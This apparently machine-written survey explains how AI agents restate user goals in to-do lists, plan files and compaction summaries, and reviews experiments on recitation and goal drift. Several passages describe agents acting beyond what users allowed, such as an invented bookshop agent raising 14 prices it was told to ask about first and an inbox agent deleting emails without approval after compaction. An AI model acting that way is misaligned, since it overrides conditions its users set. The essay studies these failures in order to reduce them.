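# How AI agents restate their own goals in to-do lists, plan files and progress notes

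## What an agent writes down while it works

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model reads before it chooses again. Developers now leave agents to work like this for hours on jobs such as writing software or comparing research papers, and many agents keep a to-do list, a plan file or progress notes as they work. These records nearly always restate what the user wanted in the agent's own words. The agent rereads that statement many times and often rewrites it, while the user's original request falls further back in the text. Restating the goal might keep the agent on its task, but it might also gradually replace the task with the agent's version of it.

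### The loop and the context window

A language model carries no memory from one step to the next and responds only to the text it receives. Software called the harness assembles that text, supplies the tools and runs the model in a loop. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical example, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes its loop. The model receives the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It answers with text, requests to use tools, or both. The harness runs the tools and feeds the results back, and the loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. If asked to fix the failing tests in one file, the agent might run the tests in its first turn, read two files in the second, edit one of them and rerun the tests in the third, and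 report back in the fourth.

A model's context is all the text the model receives at one step, and the context window is the context's maximum size. Developers measure both in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Within a session, nothing leaves the context between turns, so file contents and command outputs pile up. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that the average task in Manus, a general-purpose agent, takes around 50 tool calls. Reading one large file can add thousands of tokens. By step 50, a user's request of perhaps three sentences may have a short book's worth of tool output after it.

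Larger context windows help only partly, because agents' tasks have grown too. Several current Claude models accept a million tokens, according to Anthropic. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that one run on either of two recent agent benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models can hold.

### Compaction

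When the window is nearly full, the harness has to free space. In the usual method, called compaction, it asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the old text and lets the agent continue from the summary. Salle and colleagues say compaction usually starts when the window is 90 to 95% full. In *Context engineering*, Anthropic's Isabella He (2026) stresses how much goes into the summary: user messages, the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and even earlier summaries. So after the second compaction, the agent is working partly from a summary of a summary.

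Whether the user's request stays in the context after compaction depends on the harness. In the one that Salle and colleagues used, the summary replaced everything except the system prompt. One of their tests asked agents to rebuild a command-line program from a copy that they could run but not read. The first user message contained three rules: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the summary was missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. These figures come from only two programming tasks, and another language model judged which rules were missing. The pattern makes sense because the agent could recover its progress by re-reading its files, but the rules existed only in the context. In a collection of real sessions between users and coding agents, Salle and colleagues also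 found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

Anthropic gives its users the same warning and advises them to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file Claude Code reloads with every request, rather than in the first prompt.

Other harnesses keep the user's request unchanged. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one that keeps the system prompt, the initial task description and the most recent turns word for word and compacts only the middle. The original instruction, meaning the user's request in the user's own words with every condition attached, is therefore still in the context at step 50, though far back. If the agent's notes differ from that instruction, it can check them against the original, which an agent that has only its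 notes can't do.

A compaction summary also tends to contain a new statement of the goal. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 17 include an instruction to state the remaining work. So an agent that never wrote a to-do list may still have one after compaction.

### Lists, plans and notes

Written plans are older than the current agents. In 2023 Lei Wang and colleagues proposed plan-and-solve prompting, in which the model devises a plan and then works through it, all within one answer. The same year Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, a small program that kept a task list outside the model. It made separate model calls to carry out the top task, add new tasks and reorder the list, and included the user's objective in each call. In the coding agents of 2025, the model doing the work also managed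 the list. *What makes Claude Code so damn good* (vivek, 2025), a developer's analysis of logged network requests, contrasts this with designs in which one model writes the to-dos and another implements them. In Claude Code a single model could insert or reject items midway. The to-do tool was the third most used in those logs, after the tools for editing and reading files.

The model writes its to-do list through a tool. *Claude Code Tools* (2025) reproduces the description of one such tool, TodoWrite, as it stood in December 2025. Each item has a short text and a status of pending, in progress or completed, and the model should have exactly one item in progress at a time. The to-do tool in *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) has the same restriction and adds a priority to each item. According to the TodoWrite description, the model should also capture user requirements as to-dos as soon as they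 arrive, so restating the request is part of the design. In one worked example, a user wants a dark-mode switch in an application and asks the agent to run the tests and the build at the end. The last item on the resulting list is to run them and also to address "any failures or errors that occur", which most users would welcome but this user didn't ask for.

According to Anthropic, the harness can show the list to the user, and in current versions the model can retrieve it with a reading tool. An unsigned guide, Engineering Playbook's *TodoWrite and Task Management*, describes the list as part of the conversation state, lasting only until the session ends. Compaction summarizes the tool calls that wrote the list, as it does any other tool calls. A copy that the harness stores separately can survive compaction, but it doesn't affect the model until something puts it back into the context.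 Anthropic no longer provides the to-do tools by default on models newer than Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, because the newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list.

**The plan file** comes earlier in the job. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined how Claude Code produces one. In plan mode, the model is instructed to change only a single text file in a plans folder. When it leaves plan mode, the harness reads that file from disk and work starts from there. The prompt specifies a plan that matches the user's original request and is concise enough to scan quickly. These requirements can conflict when a request has many conditions.

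Compaction cannot remove the plan from disk, but the file has to be read again to get the plan back into the context. Right after a compaction, Claude Code re-reads up to five files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. A plan the agent has just updated may well return without the agent asking for it, but an older one may not.

Users can also approve a plan file, which they usually don't do with a to-do list. Claude Code shows the plan to the user before work begins, and in a lesson from Anthropic, an engineer corrects the plan and then commits the approved version as a reference for later stages. PhotoStructure warns against the option to clear the context when accepting a plan, because the file is then all that remains of the planning conversation. Any condition that the user mentioned but the plan left out is lost.

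Agents write **progress notes** for later sessions. A job that takes days needs several sessions, and Anthropic explains that a new Claude Code session starts without the history of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* addresses such jobs. ZhiKe AI's summary, *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, describes a first agent that sets up the project and creates a file called claude-progress.txt, and a coding agent that adds to the project in every later session, one feature at a time. AI Engineer (2026) describes how the first agent turns a loose request, such as one for a copy of the messaging program Slack, into lasting files that include a feature list. The notes survive both compaction and the end of a session, and an agent reads them when it starts again. Unless the harness also sends the original request, agents in later sessions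 see only the first agent's version of the goal.

### How the text returns to the context

A restatement is the agent's own wording of the goal, wherever the agent keeps it. Recitation is rewriting or re-reading a restatement during the work so that it sits near the end of the context. Either the agent or the harness can do this.

When the agent rewrites its to-do list, the new copy is added to the history. Each TodoWrite call passes the complete updated list, so ticking off one item repeats the wording of all the others. Manus rewrites a file called todo.md, with the same effect. The old copies stay in the history until compaction. Leaving them there saves money, because model providers can reuse their computations for text that hasn't changed since the previous step and charge less for it. Ji reports that such text cost a tenth of the normal rate for one Claude model in 2025. Editing an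 old list in place would lose the discount on everything after it.

Claude Code's newer Task tools weaken this kind of recitation, perhaps unintentionally. According to Anthropic's migration notes, one tool adds an item and another changes a single item by its number. The model can now mark an item as completed without writing out any of the list, and the tools return the full text only when the model requests it.

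A harness can restate the plan without the model having to do anything. Fan and colleagues had their harness add the current plan to the model's input at every turn, without storing the inserted copy in the history. The plan's wording stayed the same unless the model changed it through a tool.

A model that rewrites its to-do list can change the goal each time. A harness that inserts a stored plan repeats the same wording, including any mistakes nobody has corrected. An experiment on TodoWrite, where the model rewrites the list, therefore measures the effects of repetition and rewriting together, and its result may not apply to a harness that inserts a stored plan.

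### An invented task in six steps

Suppose the owner of an online bookshop gives an agent this instruction: "Update our catalogue to the supplier's new prices. If a price goes up by more than 10%, ask me before you change it."

1. The agent writes its first list. Read the supplier's file; match its titles to the catalogue; update the prices, asking the owner first about any rise over 10%; check the website.
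2. It opens the supplier's file, and 1,200 rows of titles and prices enter the context.
3. It tries to match the titles. Sixty fail, because the supplier has changed the format of its book numbers, and the agent spends a while writing a script to convert them.
4. It rewrites the list. The first two items are now complete, there is a new one for the conversion script, and the third has become shorter: "Update prices, flag rises over 10%."
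5. It runs the update. Every price changes, including 14 that rise by more than 10%, and the agent saves those 14 titles to a separate file.
6. It checks the website, marks all the items as completed and sends the owner a report with the 14 titles at the bottom.

The agent did everything right by the standard of its last list, but it never asked the owner, who wanted to decide on those 14 prices before customers saw them. At step 4, the agent had only tidied up a line while it was busy with book numbers.

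Min and Chen found a case in which a user asked an agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The compaction summary turned this into a to-do item to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in a note, including ones the friend had not asked for. The user's exact instruction stayed in the context throughout. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in a summary, and in 15 of those, the entry was a reworded condition. They traced only failures, so the count doesn't measure how often a summary entry helped a run succeed. The entries also came from a separate summarizing call, not from an agent updating its own list while it worked.

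### The two hypotheses

According to the first hypothesis, recitation keeps the model's attention on the task. Models tend to make poorer use of material in the middle of a long context, so restating the goal near the end makes it easier for the model to use. If this is right, removing the list should make the agent forget more conditions and show more goal drift, meaning that its behaviour moves further from the original instruction over a long run.

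The rival hypothesis, entrenchment, is that the agent follows its own restatement of the goal even where it differs from the original instruction. If this is right, the agent's errors should match the wording of its list. Some errors should occur while the user's own words are still in the context, and they should be harder to correct the more often the agent repeats the list.

A list can keep an agent from forgetting an instruction and also distort that instruction, even within a single run. Without a list, the bookshop agent might have forgotten the 10% rule while dealing with the trouble with the book numbers, and the owner would have received no list of titles. The agent's restatement kept the threshold but left out the requirement to ask. Measuring only how many tasks an agent completes can hide such errors. If lists rescue twenty runs from forgetting and spoil five by rewording, the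 total rises by fifteen without showing the five failures. To find them, an experiment has to include cases where the restatement and the original instruction call for different actions, and record which one the agent follows.

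## Why restating a goal could help, and how it could change the goal

The usual argument for recitation comes from Ji, one of the makers of Manus, who says that keeping the objectives among the most recent text avoids "lost-in-the-middle" problems. Ji bases this on experience building the product and gives no measurements. The argument holds only if models use recent text better than text in the middle of a long context, and if the list still matches what the user asked for.

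### Position in the context

The phrase comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Models answered best when that document came first or last, and putting it in the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, in a 2025 paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trace the pattern to the tasks a model is trained on. Training on tasks that require long-range recall favours the beginning of a text, training on tasks that depend on recent material favours the end, and a model trained on both does worst in between.

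Later studies found the effect in some settings and not in others. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the length of the input explained the disagreement. They placed a few relevant sentences at the beginning, middle or end of a long distracting text and questioned six open models about them, with context windows ranging from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the text filled no more than half of the window, the models did worst on sentences in the middle, as in 2023. When it filled more, accuracy on sentences at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy on those at the end remained higher.

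A user's request usually sits near the beginning of the context, so early in a run, recitation moves it from one good position to another. Recitation would help more with an instruction that the user added halfway through. Later, the beginning loses its advantage, and most harnesses don't compact the context until the window is nearly full. If this result carries over to agents, the argument for recitation based on position is strongest shortly before compaction.

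Newer models show a smaller effect. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 design with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. When two DeepSeek models wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, their accuracy became nearly even across positions.

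This weakens the position argument for current models, though perhaps less than it appears from the figures. Twenty documents are far less text than an agent accumulates over several hours. The models were also answering a question, so they knew what to look for. The bookshop agent runs its update without being asked whether there is a rule about price rises, and a model might find the rule whenever it is asked but still fail to apply it while doing another task. The effect also varies with the model, the length of the context and the task, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, so a figure from question answering is a poor guide to how agents behave.

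### Effects that do not depend on position

Moving the goal to the end of the context doesn't shorten the context, and length alone can hurt performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put all the evidence for a problem directly before the question and filled the space ahead of the evidence with blanks. With 30,000 tokens of blanks, the accuracy of two small open models still fell by up to 17% and 20%.

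Du and colleagues then had the model copy out the relevant evidence and solve the problem from a new prompt that contained only the copy and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised the accuracy of one of the small models from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different test. Du and colleagues also call this method reciting, but it works by removing the long context. That makes it closer to starting a new session from a notes file than to rewriting a to-do list, which keeps the long context and adds to it.

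Repetition can also help because a language model processes text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When a request is repeated, every part of the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this by sending the entire prompt twice, word for word. When the models did not reason, the repeated prompt did significantly better in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly worse in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the repeated words. With reasoning, the repeated prompt did better in 5 of 28 comparisons, worse in one, and made no clear difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because models that reason often begin by repeating the request. An earlier experiment,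 Shaier's *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeated only the question and found no effect.

An agent that restates its goal at step 40 can draw on the results of earlier steps, which might help the model relate the goal to what it has found. But Leviathan and colleagues used exact copies, so their result supports a harness that repeats the user's own words at least as much as an agent that paraphrases them.

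Updating a to-do list makes the model compare its progress with the goal, because it has to decide which items are complete and what comes next. An exact copy of the goal doesn't require that comparison. The comparison could help even if the goal's position in the context made no difference. It could also matter less for models that already reason before each action, which would fit Anthropic's decision to stop providing the to-do tools by default on its newer models. An experiment could separate the effect of position from the effect of comparison by testing a word-for-word reminder at the end of the context against a request to review progress that doesn't mention the goal.

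Restating a goal is most obviously useful when the original has disappeared from the agent's context. In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaned up an inbox under an instruction not to delete emails without approval. Across 100 sessions, it never broke this rule before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the rule. When the user's next message restated the rule, the number of sessions with violations fell to 13. Even a correct restatement, placed at the end of a context that compaction had just shortened, did not fully restore the agent's earlier behaviour. The experimenters wrote that restatement, and an agent that restates a rule for itself can also get the rule wrong.

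### Rewriting as a chain of copies

When an agent updates its list, it is likely to work from the previous version. If it works only from that version, a condition left out of one list will be missing from all the later ones.

Suppose a request has ten conditions and each rewrite keeps any given condition with probability 0.98. After 30 rewrites, the probability that a condition is still there is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so 5.5 conditions remain on average. If the agent went back to the original request every time, the thirtieth list would contain 9.8 on average. The numbers are invented, and small changes in the first probability make a large difference:

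| Probability of keeping a condition at each rewrite | Conditions left after 10 successive rewrites | After 30 successive rewrites | In any list written from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.98 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 9.5 |

The calculation assumes that every condition runs the same risk at every rewrite and that lost conditions are never restored. Such calculations usually also assume that the agent loses each condition independently of the others. With ten conditions and 30 rewrites, an average of 5.5 conditions survive whether or not losses are independent, but individual runs turn out very differently. If each condition independently has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, only about one run in 430 keeps all ten. If instead 2% of rewrites lose every condition at once, 55% of runs keep all ten and 45% end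 up with none.

If the user's request is still in the context, the agent may notice a missing condition and put it back. Suppose each missing condition has a 10% chance of returning at each rewrite. The list then has an average of 8.4 conditions after 30 rewrites and levels off at about 8.3. With a 50% chance, it levels off at 9.6. The harm from rewriting therefore depends largely on how often the model checks its list against the user's words.

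The old copies in the history may affect this too. Ji warns that language models imitate patterns in their context. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because its context already contains them. Thirty nearly identical to-do lists are the same kind of pattern. They might help the model copy a correct line faithfully, but they might also make a wrong line harder to fix, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts.

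The losses are also unlikely to be random. Psychologists have studied what happens to material passed from person to person since the 1930s. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes the theory of iterated learning, which holds that material drifts toward what the learners already expect when each one sees only the previous learner's output. This suggests that an ordinary requirement in a to-do list, such as running the tests, will survive better than an unusual one, such as asking the owner before raising certain prices. The unusual requirements are often the ones the user most needed to write down.

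### Experiments on repeated rewriting

The simplest experiments resemble the children's game of telephone. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, the original was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. The final version described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. Rephrasing within English also lost facts steadily, even with a prompt to preserve the full meaning.

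These models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. When the randomness of the model's word choice was set almost to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, presumably because the text had reached a wording that the model could reproduce unchanged. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) call the forms toward which such chains drift "attractors". A to-do list might likewise lose a few conditions early and then stop changing. If so, the calculation above overstates the later losses, because it is based on a constant risk.

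Larger models still lose content when the editing is harder. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of opposite edits, such as splitting an account ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average. Across models, about 80% of the loss came from single round trips in which the score fell by ten points or more, while the other round trips were nearly perfect. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from occasional large failures rather than steady, independent losses.

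To-do lists should fare better than these documents, because they are short and ticking off an item is an easy edit. For GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4% after 20 edits, while those of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9%. But Laban and colleagues also found that the strongest models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it. The copy-chain calculation counts only missing conditions, so it would count a line that changed from "ask" to "flag" as kept. Such a change is also harder to notice than a missing line.

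A model can also discard most of a text in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its entire collection of lessons after each task. At step 60 the collection had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One rewrite later it had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, worse than the 63.7% the agent achieved with no collection at all. The paper calls this context collapse. This is a single case, and there is far more reason to shorten an 18,000-token collection than a ten-line list. The paper's remedy was to store the lessons as separate items and have ordinary code merge in small additions. Claude Code's newer Task tools also change one item at a time, which gives the model fewer chances to reword the goal.

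*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for the copy-chain model. GPT-5.4 kept a memory of lessons from visual puzzles and updated it after each one. On 19 puzzles that it could solve every time without a memory, its accuracy fell to about 53% after ten rounds of updates. Accuracy did not fall when the model wrote the memory in one pass from the whole set. The model saw the correct solution to each puzzle as it updated the memory, so having correct material in view did not stop the memory from getting worse, although it saw only one puzzle's solution at a time.

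To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues changed what the model could do or see during an update in a longer series of puzzles. Ordinary rewriting gave 43.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 50.0% when the model could add entries but not edit old ones, and to 64.0% when it could also delete entries. It reached 70.0% when the model could only add entries and couldn't see the earlier ones. Keeping the raw records with no lessons gave 76.6%. The researchers mainly blame editing in place, but when the model could only add entries, hiding the earlier ones raised accuracy by 20 points, as one would expect if each version takes over errors from the one before. However, lessons about puzzles aren't statements of a goal, and the agent was trying to generalize from them, which encourages changes that a to-do list doesn't need.

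Compaction summaries are closer to an agent restating its goal. In the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues studied, the first summary lost almost a third of the three rules, even though the prompt had asked for constraints that should persist. After that, each summary lost about 6% of what remained, on average, which is three times the rate in the invented example. The losses continued past the tenth compaction, and by the thirtieth the summary was missing 2.65 rules on average. Results varied widely by model, from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Only some runs lasted for 30 compactions, so part of the later increase in missing rules may come from which models were used in those runs.

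The assumption of equal risk is badly wrong for the real coding sessions, where a single compaction dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build but more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Repeated summaries would therefore tend to keep a good description of the product but lose the restrictions on how to make it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions" can make the model less accurate.

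Salle and colleagues' agents no longer had the user's request, and the models in the translation and editing chains could not see the original text. These results apply to an agent that relies on its own summaries. They probably overstate the losses for an agent whose harness keeps the request in the context, though by how much depends on whether the model refers back to it.

### What the copies cost

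If an agent rewrites a 300-token list at each of 50 steps, the model produces 15,000 output tokens for the lists. If the old copies stay in the history, the model also rereads the first copy at 49 later steps, the second at 48, and so on, for a total of 1,225 rereadings, or 367,500 input tokens.

Caching makes this much cheaper. Ji gives 2025 prices for one Claude model of $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. At those prices, the extra reading would cost about $1.10 without caching and about $0.15 with it, because each copy is charged at full price once and at a tenth of that afterwards. The $0.15 excludes any fee for storing the cache. With caching, writing the lists may cost more than reading them, since the 15,000 output tokens add about $0.23 if output tokens cost five times as much as new input. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured caching over 500 agent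 sessions and found significant savings for all four models it tested, from three providers.

A harness that inserts only the current copy of the plan at each step, without storing it in the history, adds 15,000 input tokens over the same 50 steps. These tokens can't be cached because they are always new text, but they cost less than $0.05. The model also has to write the plan only when it changes. The harness has to insert the plan at the end, because a changed plan at the beginning of a 100,000-token history would raise the price of reading that history from $0.03 to $0.30 for that step.

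For the same reason, deleting old copies as the agent works rarely saves money. Removing a 300-token list with 20,000 tokens of history after it means paying full price for those 20,000 tokens once, an extra $0.054. The deletion then saves about $0.00009 per step, so the agent would need 600 more steps to break even. If the copies stay, though, they occupy 15,000 tokens by step 50, or 7.5% of a 200,000-token window, so the next compaction, which rewrites the goal again, comes slightly sooner.

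## Experiments in which the agent restates its goal or list at every step

The most direct test of recitation is to have an agent write its goal before every action, then run it again without that line and change nothing else. Researchers have mostly run such tests in text simulations, where the agent reads a description of a room or a web page and types a command. The usual baseline is ReAct, a method from 2022 in which the model writes a short thought before it acts.

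### Copying the goal before each action

At each step, the agent in *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) writes its goal, its state (such as where it is and what it is holding), a thought and an action. The goal line repeats the user's task almost word for word, for example "put a hot apple in fridge", and never changes during a run.

The experiments used three simulations. ALFWorld had 134 household tasks of up to 50 steps, WebShop had 100 shopping tasks of up to 15 steps, and TextCraft, which is based on the game Minecraft, had 100 crafting tasks of up to 40 steps. Averaged over five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, StateAct scored 66% on ALFWorld compared with ReAct's 58%, 28% compared with 26% on WebShop, and 31% compared with 23% on TextCraft.

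Those gains could come from the goal line or from the state. But Rozanov and Rei also tested the other combinations, which gives four pairs of agents that differ only in the goal line. Each cell shows the average score in percent without the line and then with it:

| What else the agent writes | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 51 → 63 | 19 → 24 | 27 → 26 |
| Thought and action (ReAct) | 58 → 65 | 26 → 18 | 23 → 30 |
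| State and action | 51 → 56 | 31 → 29 | 22 → 21 |
| State, thought and action (StateAct) | 58 → 66 | 18 → 28 | 34 → 31 |

On ALFWorld the goal line helped in all four pairs, by 8 points on average. On the other two it helped some agents and hurt others, and the average effect was about one point. (An appendix gives one model a higher ALFWorld score, which would turn the 66 into 68.)

The ALFWorld gain also came mainly from weak models. Adding only the goal line to ReAct raised Qwen2.5-7B from 10% to 39%, and Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the five models, from 89% to 91%.

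Some of the variation probably has nothing to do with remembering the goal. One model's WebShop score fell from 32% to zero when it had to write the goal before a bare action, which looks more like trouble with the output format than losing track of the goal. In a separate GPT-3.5 test, putting the same four items into JSON, a structured data format, cut StateAct's ALFWorld score from 77% to 59%, more than twice the average effect of the goal line.

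Rozanov and Rei argue that the goal line matters most in long runs, but their step counts support this only weakly. With GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, the full agent took 19.1 steps on average. It took 20.1 without the goal line, 22.5 without the state, and 23.8 without the thought.

The original task normally stayed in the context, at the start of the interaction. However, the appendix prints code that trims each prompt to its last 16,000 characters, or 8,192 for Gemma. If the experiments used this code as printed, some long runs lost the task description and kept only the restated copies. In that case, Gemma should have benefited most from the goal line on ALFWorld, but it did not.

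### Comparing progress with the goal

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) told the agent to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before each action. In one of their examples, the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet, and the agent writes that it has found the bottle and is now closer to placing it there. The agent rewords the goal each time to reflect what has just happened. ReflAct therefore resembles updating a to-do list more than StateAct does, although the user's task again stays in the history.

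Success on ALFWorld rose from 85.1% under ReAct to 93.3% with GPT-4o, and from 29.1% to 60.5% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where GPT-4o rose from 55.9% to 57.8% and Llama from 27.5% to 33.2%.

To find what caused the improvement, Kim and colleagues had Llama do only part of the reflection. When it wrote only its goal before acting, it completed 20.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, about the same as when it wrote nothing (21.6%). Writing both its state and its goal gave 29.9%, and adding a thought about the next action gave 39.6%. Relating the state to the goal gave 60.5%. This fits the idea that updating a list helps because the model has to compare its progress with the goal. It fits less well with StateAct's result, where a goal line alone added 12 points for agents that otherwise wrote only an action.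 Differences in the models or prompts could explain the conflict.

Later studies reproduced only part of the ReflAct result. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reimplemented the agents in a single codebase. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o still scored 9 points higher with ReflAct than with ReAct, but Llama reached only 35.8% with ReflAct, compared with 60.5% in the original study, although its ReAct score was close to the original. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4o did slightly worse with ReflAct than with ReAct. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-flash. On ALFWorld, ReflAct scored 71.6%, ReAct 85.1%, and an agent that wrote no thoughts 79.9%. ReflAct scored higher than ReAct on ScienceWorld and TextCraft but lower on WebShop. Both papers used ReflAct as a baseline for their own methods, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline. Even so,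 we can't assume that ReflAct will help a newer model.

Jung and Jung also tested the effect of having a plan separately from the effect of using it. In their method, the agent writes four sub-goals before it starts, and these stay near the beginning of the context. At each step, the agent names the sub-goal it is working on and reflects on its progress toward it. With Llama on ScienceWorld, plain ReflAct completed 25.6% of tasks. Adding the plan to the context raised this by only 1.9 points, and telling the agent to reflect on the current sub-goal added another 6.1.

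Some of these plans failed because they repeated the request without saying how to carry it out. For example, a plan for melting a substance might include the sub-goal of changing it to a liquid but not mention a heat source. Llama earned partial credit on 14 of 18 melting and freezing tasks and completed none.

Reminding an agent at every opportunity may also be worse than reminding it occasionally. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model kept notes on the agent's run and decided at regular intervals whether to remind it of something, such as a requirement or a failed attempt. Selective reminders worked better than constant ones. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, while Opus 4.6 gained 2.4 points from the same help. Some of Sonnet's gain may be due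 to advice from a stronger model.

### A to-do list for navigation

The closest match to coding agents' to-do lists comes from robot navigation. In *Uni-LaViRA*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows directions, searches for objects and answers questions about buildings it has never seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses the direction, a smaller model picks a target in the camera image, and ordinary software moves the robot.

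Each item on the agent's list has a description, a status (pending or completed) and a result, which records the visual evidence that the item is complete. The model writes the first list from the user's instruction and the first camera views. At every later decision, it receives the instruction, the current views, a history and the latest list. Before choosing an action, it can mark items as completed, reword pending ones, add new ones or remove any that no longer apply. If it marks an item as completed without giving a result, the software changes it back to pending.

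Ding and colleagues tested the agent with and without the list on 100 episodes from each of six benchmarks, and repeated everything three times. They also switched off a second feature, which lets the agent return to an earlier location and choose again after seeing what went wrong.

| Task | Success with list (%) | Success without list (%) | Gain from list (points) | Gain from list when the agent cannot backtrack (points) |
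|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route directions | 60.7 | 49.3 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| Long route directions | 51.3 | 44.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Object search | 77.7 | 73.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Object search, wider vocabulary | 60.0 | 57.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Questions about a building | 54.7 | 48.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Drone flight | 40.0 | 34.3 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Average | 57.4 | 51.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

The list helped on every benchmark, and it also helped a recent, capable model. But more than half of the average gain disappeared when the agent could not backtrack. Ding and colleagues suggest that a list without backtracking commits the agent to a plan it can't correct. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, found something similar with an agent that keeps a stack of sub-goals, checks them and diagnoses repeated failures. When they removed either the checking or the diagnosis but kept the stack, the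 agent sometimes did worse than plain ReAct.

If lists help mainly by preventing forgetting, they should help most with long instructions, but the results are mixed. The full agent gained more from the list on short directions, which average 29 words, than on long ones, which average about 120. Without backtracking, the agent gained more on the long ones. The list was meant to stop the agent from halting at the first landmark that matched the instruction. Even with the list, about a third of the runs with long directions ended too early at the wrong place.

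The agent writes the list items itself and may reword them at any step, so entrenchment is possible in principle. But the software supplies the original instruction next to the list at every decision, so the agent never has to rely on the list to know what the user asked for. Removing the list also removes the requirement to give evidence for each completed item, and that requirement could account for some of the gain.

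### Storing a robot's plan and enforcing it

Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, compared four ways a robot could use a plan. In the first, the agent had only a prompt. In the second, the model wrote a plan that the software did not keep. In the third, the plan stayed in a scratchpad that the model could see throughout the task. In the fourth, the software also allowed only the next action in the stored plan, unless the agent explicitly made a new plan.

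The researchers tested four models in simulation, with 20 trials for each combination of model, task and configuration. The easy task was to answer a question about a facility. The medium task was to work out which room the user meant and go there. In the hard task, a user showed the robot a landmark, talked about other things and later asked to be taken back to it. Pooling the models gives 80 trials per cell:

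| Configuration | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 65% | 63% | 44% |
| Plan not kept | 74% | 76% | 54% |
| Plan kept in scratchpad | 85% | 79% | 56% |
| Actions bound to stored plan | 89% | 85% | 68% |

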